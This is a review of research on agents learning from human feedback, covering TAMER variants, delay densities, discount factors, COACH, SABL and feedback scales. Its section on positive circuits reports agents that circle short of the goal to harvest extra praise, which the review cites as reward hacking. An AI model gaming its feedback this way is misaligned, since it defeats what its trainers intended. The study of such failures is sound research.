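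In the Bowling experiment, nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes, and by the end it had passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. Two deep reinforcement learning programs trained on the game score learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

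Five people also trained agents with the original linear TAMER, and these agents did not learn to play either. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which is plausible for a task with images as input. But Deep TAMER also reused feedback, and the experiment did not test how much this contributed to the difference. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER later struggled in more complex three-dimensional environments.

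### DQN-TAMER: feedback that is late, irregular and temporary

The Bowling trainers had agreed to pay attention for 15 minutes. Outside an experiment, a trainer may miss many actions and leave before the agent has finished learning. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied these conditions with simulated trainers, which were short programs that gave feedback according to a fixed rule.

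Their main test was a maze of eight by eight squares. The simulated trainer gave +1 if a move brought the agent closer to the goal, counting the squares across and up and ignoring walls, and −1 if it did not. Arakawa and colleagues then made this feedback less convenient in three ways:

- **Delay:** the feedback arrived after 0, 1 or 2 further steps, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.
- **Missed feedback:** the trainer responded to each step only with a certain probability, which the researchers varied.
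- **An end to feedback:** in some tests, the trainer stopped for good after 30 episodes.

The agent also received an ordinary reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step. The simplest way to use both signals is to add the feedback to this reward and credit the sum to the latest action. With the delays above, this method credits only 30% of the feedback to the right action. If the agent steps towards the goal and then away from it, praise for the first step may arrive after the second and be credited to it instead.

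Arakawa and colleagues state that feedback can have a "negative" effect on an agent that ignores the delay, leaving it worse off than with no feedback. The maze results they describe are milder. Without delay, an agent that added the feedback to its reward did better than DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, trained on the ordinary reward alone. With delay, the two did about equally well, so the feedback no longer helped.

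Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps the two signals apart. It learns the action value Q(s, a) from the ordinary reward and, as in Deep TAMER, the predicted feedback Ĥ(s, a) from the trainer. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, falling to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. The trainer's influence is therefore greatest early on, when the agent knows little about the reward, and gradually declines.

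To allow for delay, the program spread each judgement equally over three possible steps. These equal weights deliberately differed from the true probabilities, which the designer of a real system would not know. DQN-TAMER still learned faster and reached higher rewards than DQN alone, Deep TAMER, or DQN with the feedback added to its reward. It also did best in a second simulated task, in which a taxi had to collect a passenger and drop them off. A rough guess at the delay was good enough in these tests, although it covered every delay that could occur.

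All the methods that used feedback performed worse when feedback was less frequent, and Deep TAMER's performance declined most. Deep TAMER also seemed to stop improving when the feedback ended, because it had nothing else to learn from, whereas DQN-TAMER could keep learning from the ordinary reward. DQN-TAMER loses this advantage in tasks where nobody can write a reward function, which are the tasks where a trainer is most useful.

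The simulations allowed 30 runs of each test under controlled conditions, but they made learning easier for the agent than human trainers would. Unlike the trainers of Sophie and Cobot, the simulated trainer gave feedback at a steady average rate until it stopped. Its criteria for feedback also never changed.

Only one real person gave feedback in the study, in a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera filmed the person's face, and a neural network converted a happy expression into +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust into −1. The network misclassified about 15% of the expressions. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned the maze efficiently, but they give no comparison with a car that received no feedback.

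### Why there is no standard delay density

Researchers have used very different densities with TAMER and its successors.

| System | Assumed delay | Length of one action |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (2009) | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | 0.15 s |
| The robot Nexi (2013) | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 s | 1.5 or 2.5 s |
| Deep TAMER (2017) | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | About 0.05 s |
| DQN-TAMER (2018) | 0, 1 or 2 steps, equally likely | One step of a simulation |

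Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) based an early proposal, in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, on a 1984 experiment by the psychologist William Hockley, who measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. The distribution of times rose quickly to a peak and then fell slowly. Knox, Fasel and Stone approximated it with a gamma density, a standard lopsided curve, with a shape parameter of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28 seconds. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used the same curve.

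The calculation in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) would give the three actions in the example credits of about 0.20, 0.34 and 0.29, from oldest to newest, and leave 0.17 for anything earlier.

Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER performed well with a wide uniform density and very poorly with the gamma density. The gamma density puts more than 90% of delays below 1.5 seconds, while a uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds puts only about a third there. Deep TAMER may have performed worse with the gamma density because people training a bowler wait to see where the ball goes, which takes longer than finding an item on a display. Poole and Lee call the best choice of density "unclear and largely unexplored".

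Delays also differ from person to person. Knox, Fasel and Stone suggested timing each trainer on a visual search task before training and adjusting the gamma density to fit. This would measure how fast someone reacts, but it could miss the time they spend deciding whether a move was good, since that time varies with the task.

The robot can also add a delay. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER with aggregate labels to teach Nexi, a wheeled robot, five behaviours such as approaching an object or turning away from it. Nexi started moving a moment after each new command. The program timed actions from the command, but the trainer could judge only the visible movement, so the program sometimes assigned feedback to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer a clearer action to judge. Knox was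 the only trainer, so the experiment does not show how much delays vary between people.

Some later systems do not estimate a delay density. GUIDE, for instance, shifts its continuous feedback earlier by a fixed time. But neither a fixed shift nor a delay density can handle feedback on something the agent has not done yet, such as the rewards Sophie's trainers gave for an unused bowl.

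## Knox and Stone's discounting experiments: how far ahead a judgement should count

A TAMER agent compares actions only by the feedback it expects for each one, so its discount factor is 0. Whether this is wise depends on how far the trainer's judgements already account for an action's later effects.

In the earlier robot arm example, a trainer who had thought through all the consequences would rate each move by its action value, 9.05 for moving right and 7.28 for moving left. TAMER would correctly move right. An agent that added up its future ratings with a discount factor of 0.9 would move left. The direct route has three ratings (9.05, 9.5 and 10), with a discounted total of about 25.7, while the detour to the left has five, with a total of about 35.9. Every rating already includes the 10 points for pressing the button, so the agent counts those points several times and prefers the longer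 route.

Ignoring future feedback can also be a mistake. If the trainer stays silent until the robot presses the button and then gives +10, an agent with a discount factor of 0 learns to press the button when directly above it, but does not learn to prefer the moves that lead there. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) note in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that rating only the present step is convenient for trainers, who need not think ahead, but they cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give feedback this way.

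Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested which discount factors work with the feedback people give. They had noticed that designers of earlier systems that learned from human feedback usually chose low ones, a pattern nobody had pointed out or explained. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75, while researchers who write the reward function by hand rarely go below 0.9.

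### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone proposed an explanation based on trainers' tendency to give more praise than criticism. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, every step earns +1, and the attempt ends at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Walking in a circle forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent avoids the goal.

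A bigger reward at the goal would help only if it were very large. In this example, the trainer would have to give more than 10 for the final step, or more than 100 if the discount factor were 0.99. With a discount factor of 1, the circle has infinite value, so no finite reward would be enough.

Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more praise than criticism. A trainer can create one without praising everything. For example, steps towards the goal might earn +1 and steps away −0.5 on average, because the trainer lets some mistakes pass. An agent one step from the goal can finish or keep stepping back and forth.

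| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of stepping back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

With the same feedback, the agent therefore learns the task at the two lower discount factors but turns back just before the goal at the two higher ones. Poole and Lee describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits the feedback in ways the trainer did not intend.

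### Tasks that end at the goal

Knox and Stone first reused feedback from the mountain car experiment. TAMER had fitted a model to each of 19 trainers, and they had a reinforcement learning program use each model's predictions as its reward, testing 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, the car ended up failing to reach the top within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result, with all 19 models. At 0.99, this happened with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the program collected more predicted praise per attempt at 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the failing cars, and all five were going round in circuits.

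These trainers had taught an agent with a discount factor of 0, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. For a fairer test, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which looks ahead during training. It learns the feedback model Ĥ(s, a) as TAMER does, and at the same time uses a standard planning method called value iteration to calculate how much future feedback each state leads to:

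V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, which VI-TAMER finds from its map of the task. The agent takes the action that gives the bracketed expression its highest value. If γ is 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER chooses actions exactly as TAMER does.

A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each step lasted about 0.8 seconds. During each step, VI-TAMER updated the value of every square about 40 times, so it could adjust its plan within a few steps of new feedback. A failure to reach the water would therefore come from the discount factor and not from poor planning.

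Online workers trained the frog by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Training stopped after the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they excluded incomplete records and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained.

Success fell as the discount factor rose. The group sizes and reported significance tests imply that the frog reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the differences between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03) and between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) are statistically significant.

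Two thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, including everyone at a discount factor of 0 but only a minority at 0.99 and 1. Some trainers had evidently adapted to an agent that behaved worse when praised. One person in the 0.9 group reported that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked". Within each group, the frogs that never reached the water had trainers who gave the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

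Knox and Stone then found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 feedback models. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished the frog had still created one. Avoiding positive circuits seems to require an unnatural amount of punishment.

A designer could avoid them by converting all feedback to negative numbers, so that the agent would try to finish quickly. Knox and Stone reject this because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is a success. If the maze also had a pit that ended the attempt, the frog might jump into it to stop losing points.

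In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a scale on which adding up judgements would be harmless. They studied people's choices between pairs of clips and argue that these choices reflect how far each action falls short of the best one available. On this scale, the robot arm's move to the right scores 0 and its move to the left scores 7.28 − 9.05 = −1.77. Since no action scores above 0, no loop can add up to a positive total, and they prove that the best policy is then the same for every discount factor.

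However, a model fitted to real choices will contain errors, and if some scores come out above 0, the agent can again gain by repeating a loop. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent simply take the action with the highest score, as TAMER does. They point out that fine-tuning chatbots such as ChatGPT with human feedback already works in a similar way, because it in effect sets the discount factor to 0 even though a conversation has many turns.

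### Sending the agent back to the start

In the maze, the frog could receive no more praise once it reached the water. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the maze a continuing task. When the frog reached the water, it reappeared at the start, and the program treated this as an ordinary step.

In the back-and-forth example, an agent that always moves towards the goal now earns +1 at every step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 10, compared with 2.11 for stepping back and forth. If a generous trainer adds 0.5 to every judgement, the value of every route rises by 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, so their order stays the same. In a task that ends, however, the extra 0.5 per step favours whichever route takes longest.

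The researchers repeated the maze experiment with this change and analysed data from 107 new trainers. The frog reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at a discount factor of 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. There were no significant differences among the discount factors below 1. A discount factor of 1 suits a task without an end poorly, because any two loops that earn praise both have infinite value. More praise no longer went with failure, and at discount factors up to 0.9, trainers who gave a higher share of praise had more success.

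Discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 worked about equally well, so these results alone give no reason to prefer an agent that looks ahead. To look for a reason, Knox and Stone tested the successful frogs in situations their trainers might not have covered. They started each frog from each of ten squares that were off the shortest route, and 18 of the 19 frogs trained at 0.99 found the water from all ten. Frogs trained at lower discount factors were less likely to succeed from all ten, although they may also have visited those squares less during training.

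Next, the researchers blocked the shortest route to the water. Nine of the 19 frogs trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. At 0, a frog learns only which move its trainer likes in each square, which is no help once that move is impossible. At 0.99, it can also learn that the water is worth reaching and use its map to plan a new route. The ten frogs that failed at 0.99 may have had trainers who praised each correct step and gave little extra for reaching the water. Several trainers said they rewarded correct moves and punished the rest, which can teach a frog the route but not that the water is the goal.

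### When the agent can plan only nearby

VI-TAMER could update all 30 squares many times per step, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. Many reinforcement learning programs mainly update states they have just visited or could soon reach. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that works this way, called aVI-TAMER. It repeatedly simulates possible routes of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position.

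With a discount factor of 0.99 in the continuing maze, this version took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. It did not do clearly better when the task continued after the water was reached than when the task ended there.

The researchers again suspect that praise caused this. Every square starts with a value of 0. As the trainer praises the frog, the values of the squares around it rise above 0, while distant squares that the program has not updated stay at 0, even if they lead to the water. The frog therefore tends to stay where it is. The trainer cannot correct this by praising moves near the water, because the frog never goes there.

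Starting every square with a high value would push the frog to explore. But it would spend a long time doing things its trainer had just punished, and Knox and Stone expect this would frustrate and confuse people. They suggest a milder version, which starts from an estimate of the average feedback, might work, but they did not test it.

Poor planning can even help when the discount factor is badly chosen. In another experiment, the maze also contained a pit, which was closer to the start than the water. When reaching either the pit or the water ended the task, aVI-TAMER succeeded significantly more often than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. VI-TAMER in the continuing version was still the most successful of the four combinations. Knox and Stone recommend a low discount factor for practical systems, where planning over every state is rarely possible.

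### Why the length of a step matters

A discount factor applies once per step, so its effect in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. If each step takes d seconds, feedback that arrives T seconds later has a weight of

γ^(T/d)

In 2011, Pilarski and colleagues trained a prosthesis controller with a discount factor of 0.99, well above the low values preferred in other early work, but it still discounted steeply over time because its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. Knox and Stone calculate that feedback one second ahead, or 200 steps, kept only about 13% of its weight (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134). In the maze, where steps lasted 0.8 seconds, the same discount factor would leave almost 99%. The frog would need a discount factor of about 0.2 to discount as steeply as the prosthesis controller.

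| System | Discount factor | Length of a step | Time until future feedback loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | 0.7 | About 3.5 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| VI-TAMER | 0.99 | 0.8 s | 55 s |
| VI-TAMER | 0.9 | 0.8 s | 5 s |
| Prosthesis controller | 0.99 | 0.005 s | 0.34 s |

Cobot had the lowest discount factor in the table but looked furthest ahead in time.

Step length becomes a practical problem when a designer replaces occasional key presses with continuous feedback. Suppose a trainer holds a slider at +0.5, the program reads it once a second, and the discount factor is 0.9. Looping forever then has a discounted return of 5. If the program reads the slider ten times a second with the same discount factor, the return is still 5, but the agent looks only a tenth as far ahead in time.

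The designer can restore the original horizon by raising the discount factor to 0.9^0.1, or about 0.9895. The loop is then worth about 48, because the agent collects ten times as many readings. A single reward of 10 for reaching the goal would have outweighed the loop before, but no longer does. Multiplying each reading by the length of a step, here 0.1 seconds, brings the loop's value back to about 4.8.

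Rescaling does not remove the bias, though. If a trainer leaves the slider slightly above neutral while deciding on a judgement, an agent that adds up the readings can raise its total by moving in a loop.

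## COACH and SABL: feedback that thins out, and what silence means

Trainers often stop praising an action once the agent performs it reliably, as two of Cobot's most active users seem to have done. If the agent counts silence as a reward of zero, it may then abandon the action. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 1 for the right action and 0.3 for a worse one, and after each action it moves its prediction for that action a tenth of the way towards the reward it receives. If the trainer falls silent, the prediction for the right action drops below 0.3 after 12 repetitions, and the agent switches to the worse action.

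TAMER avoids this by leaving its model unchanged when the trainer is silent, but it can still unlearn an action when praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded staying still with many rapid presses, which TAMER added together, and then taught the robot to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with one press, it drove forward. One press was less reward than TAMER had predicted, so the praise lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving forward.

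Two algorithms handle increasingly sparse feedback differently. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), from the same paper, treats a judgement as a comparison with what the agent usually does. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) uses the trainer's habits to infer whether silence means "right" or "wrong".

### One step, three different ratings

Trainers might give less feedback over time simply because they get tired, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for stronger evidence that people take the agent's current policy into account. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and 0 meant "do nothing".

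The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so the ratings had no effect on it. The dog's first two attempts differed between three groups of workers. On its third and last attempt, it always took a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The researchers then compared the groups' ratings for the first step of this last attempt, which was the same step in every group.

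| Group | First two attempts | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | The detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | The shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group's ratings differed significantly from those of every other group (p < 0.01). Tiredness cannot explain this, since workers in every group had already rated two attempts.

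COACH's explanation is that people's feedback follows the advantage. In the robot arm example, the advantage of moving right shrinks as the robot chooses that move more often, and it reaches 0 when the robot always chooses it. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would gradually stop praising the move.

The advantage can also change sign. Suppose the dog's three routes have values of 2 (through the green squares), 5 (the detour) and 8 (the shortest safe route). The detour has an advantage of +3 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −3 for one that always takes the shortest safe route.

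The ratings only partly fit this pattern. The steady group should have given ratings near 0, but its ratings were significantly negative. Their average was lower than the degrading group's, though the difference was not significant. People in the steady group may have compared the detour with the best route, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but not that people report the advantage.

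The idea has still been influential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to computer-generated signals and argues that any signal defined relative to the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### How COACH updates the policy

COACH adapts a standard design called actor-critic. One part of the program, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

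θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises log π(a|s) fastest, so positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Silence counts as f = 0 and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose a robot can move only right or left. It has one adjustable preference for each move, and a standard formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. If the learning rate is 0.5 and both moves are equally likely, one "good" (+1) for moving right raises the probability of that move from 50% to 62%. If the probability is already 90%, the same praise raises it only to 91%, while punishing one of the robot's rare moves to the left raises it to 96%.

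The trainer can therefore stop praising a learned action and respond only to mistakes. Weak praise does no harm either, because COACH does not compare it with a prediction.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would improve it further. To give exactly this feedback, trainers would have to read the agent's action probabilities, but in practice they can only estimate its policy by watching it.

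### A fixed delay and a fading memory

TAMER uses a probability density to divide late feedback among recent actions. COACH instead assumes a fixed delay of d steps and keeps an eligibility trace, a decaying memory of the actions before that point. At each step t, it updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(aₜ₋d|sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α f e

Each action adds its gradient to the trace, and the factor λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the gradients already there. The action from d steps ago gets the most credit, and earlier ones get steadily less.

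The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the researchers set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, they set λ to 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. They also kept a second trace with a λ of 0.9999, in which the credit took nearly four minutes to halve. A reward of +4 used this trace, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions with one press.

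### A robot and a Minecraft agent

One of the researchers used a game controller to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple behaviours, such as following a ball. TAMER learned these three too, but it tended to forget earlier lessons and needed the same feedback again.

The trainer built the other two behaviours out of parts, and TAMER learned neither. The first was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then to do the same with the cylinder, but with TAMER the robot lost some of the ball training while learning the cylinder. For the second, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. With COACH, the robot afterwards went to the cylinder by itself. TAMER spread each judgement only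 over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so the +4 could not reinforce the whole approach.

This comparison favoured COACH. Its only trainer was one of its designers, who deliberately reduced praise for learned actions and gave stronger feedback for bigger improvements.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced COACH's simple policy with a neural network that learned from screen images in Minecraft. Their version, Deep COACH, stored each judgement with up to ten preceding steps and learned from these records repeatedly. It also kept the probabilities of the actions close together and always took the most likely one, so that a few judgements could visibly change what the agent did.

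Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 judgements. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it kept stopping, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved. Most of their feedback was negative, whereas Sophie's trainers had mostly given praise. Both trainers knew how the algorithm worked, so their feedback is weak evidence of how other people would train it.

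### What if trainers give another kind of feedback?

Shah and colleagues analysed what COACH would learn from three kinds of feedback:

- **Reward feedback** rates only the immediate result of a step.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Advantage feedback** compares the action with the agent's current average.

They conclude that COACH should converge on a good policy with advantage feedback. The trace passes some of the feedback on later steps back to earlier actions, but this later feedback cancels out on average because, in any state, the advantages of the possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them, add up to zero.

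With reward feedback, COACH needs the trace to credit an action for what it leads to. But it has no discount factor, so it can give later rewards too much weight. In one example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is better only if the task's discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH learns to go left regardless.

Shah and colleagues expect the same flaw to lead COACH to a poor policy with policy feedback, but simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues suggest otherwise. In an 8 by 5 grid, COACH learned well from feedback of +1 for each correct move, a bonus at the goal and penalties for squares to avoid. In this test λ was 0, so COACH credited each judgement to a single action and could not overvalue later feedback. With reward feedback, COACH performed poorly at the same setting and learned reasonable behaviour only when the researchers raised λ to 0.9.

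Shah and colleagues propose E-COACH (episodic COACH) to correct the flaw. It multiplies each update by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps since the attempt began, and it does not let the trace decay during an attempt. They prove that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of feedback.

Their proof for policy feedback assumes that the feedback never ends, so following the target policy always earns the most. If the attempt ends at the goal, the agent may earn more by repeating one of Knox and Stone's positive circuits than by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping away from the goal and back forever is worth about 4.7, compared with 1 for finishing. Q-learning got stuck in such loops in the 2017 simulations, although Shah and colleagues expect it to learn the target policy from policy feedback.

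| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | Can overvalue later rewards | Poor in the 2021 analysis, good in the 2017 simulations | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges if feedback never ends | Converges |
| TAMER | Fails when the best action pays off later | Works if the agent tries enough actions | Unreliable in simulations |
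| Q-learning | Converges | Can loop if the task ends at the goal | Mixed results, no proof |

With advantage feedback, 29% of the TAMER runs in the 2017 simulations failed to improve over 100 attempts, and 14% of the Q-learning runs still did badly after 100. The TAMER figure needs some caution because, according to the formula in the paper, the simulations used a simplified version that added each judgement to a running total, whereas TAMER normally moves a prediction towards the judgement.

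### SABL: learning from silence

The trainer's silence does COACH no harm, but COACH learns nothing from it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues point out in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) that silence can be as informative as a button press if the program knows the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish, so when they withhold a treat, the dog has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, silence probably means the behaviour was correct.

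SABL keeps a probability that each action is the right one in a given situation, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability before the silence, r the share of right actions after which the trainer stays silent, and w the share of wrong ones. The new probability is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

Suppose a trainer stays silent after 70% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. Starting from an even chance, one silence raises the probability that the action was right to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5%. A second silence after the same action raises it to 98%. For a trainer who mostly praises, and so stays silent after 10% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, the first silence lowers the probability to 12.5%. If the two rates are equal, silence doesn't change the probability.

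The full model also allows for trainers who misjudge an action. If the first trainer misjudges 10% of both right and wrong actions, silence raises the probability that the action was right only to 80%. An explicit "good" raises it to 90%, however often the trainer stays silent.

The designer rarely knows these habits in advance, so a second version, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. It then uses these rates to interpret silence elsewhere, which may improve its estimate of the habits.

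### Training a dog to chase rats

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the fuller account of two online studies with volunteers, many of them dog trainers. A virtual dog stood in a field while rats approached from 12 points around the edge, one every two seconds. The dog had to learn which of four directions to run in for each point. The volunteers could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

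The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether people gave explicit feedback on more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. People mostly gave both kinds of feedback in 93 sessions, mostly praised right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125, and mostly ignored right actions and gave feedback on wrong ones in six. In the remaining three, they gave little feedback of any kind.

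These proportions depend on who the trainers are. When paid online workers trained the same dog, they used both kinds of feedback in 85% of sessions and mostly praised in only 14%.

The first study compared SABL with two programs that treated feedback as a number. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the right direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the program that ignored silence and 19% for the other.

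The two numerical programs did about equally well, so the study does not show that counting silence as zero is harmful. It also does not show that interpreting silence helps, because the researchers had set SABL to assume equal rates of silence after right and wrong actions, which meant it ignored silence too. SABL's lead must have come from other differences. For example, it counted only the last press after each move, which let people correct a slip, while the other programs added up all the presses.

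The second study is a better test of what silence can add, because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two were about equally fast at getting three quarters of the directions right. I-SABL did better only later, as expected, because it first has to learn the trainer's habits. The participants suited I-SABL well, since they began about three quarters of the sessions by mostly praising, compared with fewer than half in the first study.

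Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test what happens when SABL makes the wrong assumption. The agent worked in a 15-by-15 grid and had to identify which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, correct assumption | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, opposite assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
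| Mostly praises | 69 | 65 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

I-SABL needed about 15 explicit judgements from the trainer who mostly punished, compared with 54 from the one who mostly praised. As the agent improved, the punishing trainer had less to punish, and I-SABL could learn from the silence. However, few people in the volunteer studies trained mostly by punishing.

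### When the meaning of silence changes

SABL and I-SABL both assume that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session. Fading praise breaks this assumption. Suppose SABL assigns a 99% probability to an action being right, and its model has the trainer staying silent after 10% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, which is accurate at first. If the trainer then stops praising because the agent has learned the action, three silences in a row reduce that probability to 22%. The same silences would leave COACH's policy unchanged. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the trainer's habits, but it fits one pair of silence rates to the whole session.

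Some of the volunteers described changing their habits in this way. One rewarded every correct response at first, then only random ones, and ignored mistakes throughout. Loftin and colleagues found that in about 85% of the first study's sessions, people stayed in the same category in both halves. But the categories are so broad that someone could go from praising every right action to praising 55% of them without changing category.

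Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the meaning of silence more directly. They asked 26 people to judge recorded Pac-Man moves by pressing a "correct" or a "bad" button. On average, people stayed silent after 30% of the moves. A program learned better when it counted these silences as "good" than when it counted them as "bad". This was true even with feedback from people the researchers had told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

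The recordings probably contributed to this result, because they showed fairly skilful play. When Cederborg and colleagues replaced all the human judgements, a program that counted every recorded move as "good" also did better than one that counted every move as "bad". The teachers were also judging fixed recordings, so they could not see the learner improve and had no reason to give less praise over time.

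## STEADY: a good/bad button compared with a 0-10 scale

With a scale from 0 to 10, a trainer can give weaker praise by choosing a lower number, whereas a trainer with only a "good" and a "bad" button can only press less often. The scale should suit an algorithm like COACH, which is designed for feedback that varies in strength, but researchers have mostly tested COACH and TAMER with two or three levels.

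Many researchers distrust finer scales because they expect people to use them inconsistently. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, for example, warn that people usually give non-optimal numerical rewards. Yu and colleagues tested this view in their button study. They also developed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), a filter that turns 0-10 ratings into good/bad labels of varying strength.

### What extra levels can add

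One bit of information is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A judgement with n levels carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a good/bad button and about 3.46 bits for a 0-10 scale, which has eleven levels. In principle, one rating on the scale could therefore replace more than three button presses. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which binary ratings are quick and easy to give but the robot needs more of them.

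People are unlikely to reach the 3.46-bit limit. In classic psychology experiments on simple qualities such as pitch, loudness and length, people could typically tell apart only about four to ten levels. A scale is also harder for the program to interpret. The step from 5 to 7 may mean more to a trainer than the step from 3 to 5, and one person may give a 6 as praise while another gives it as criticism.

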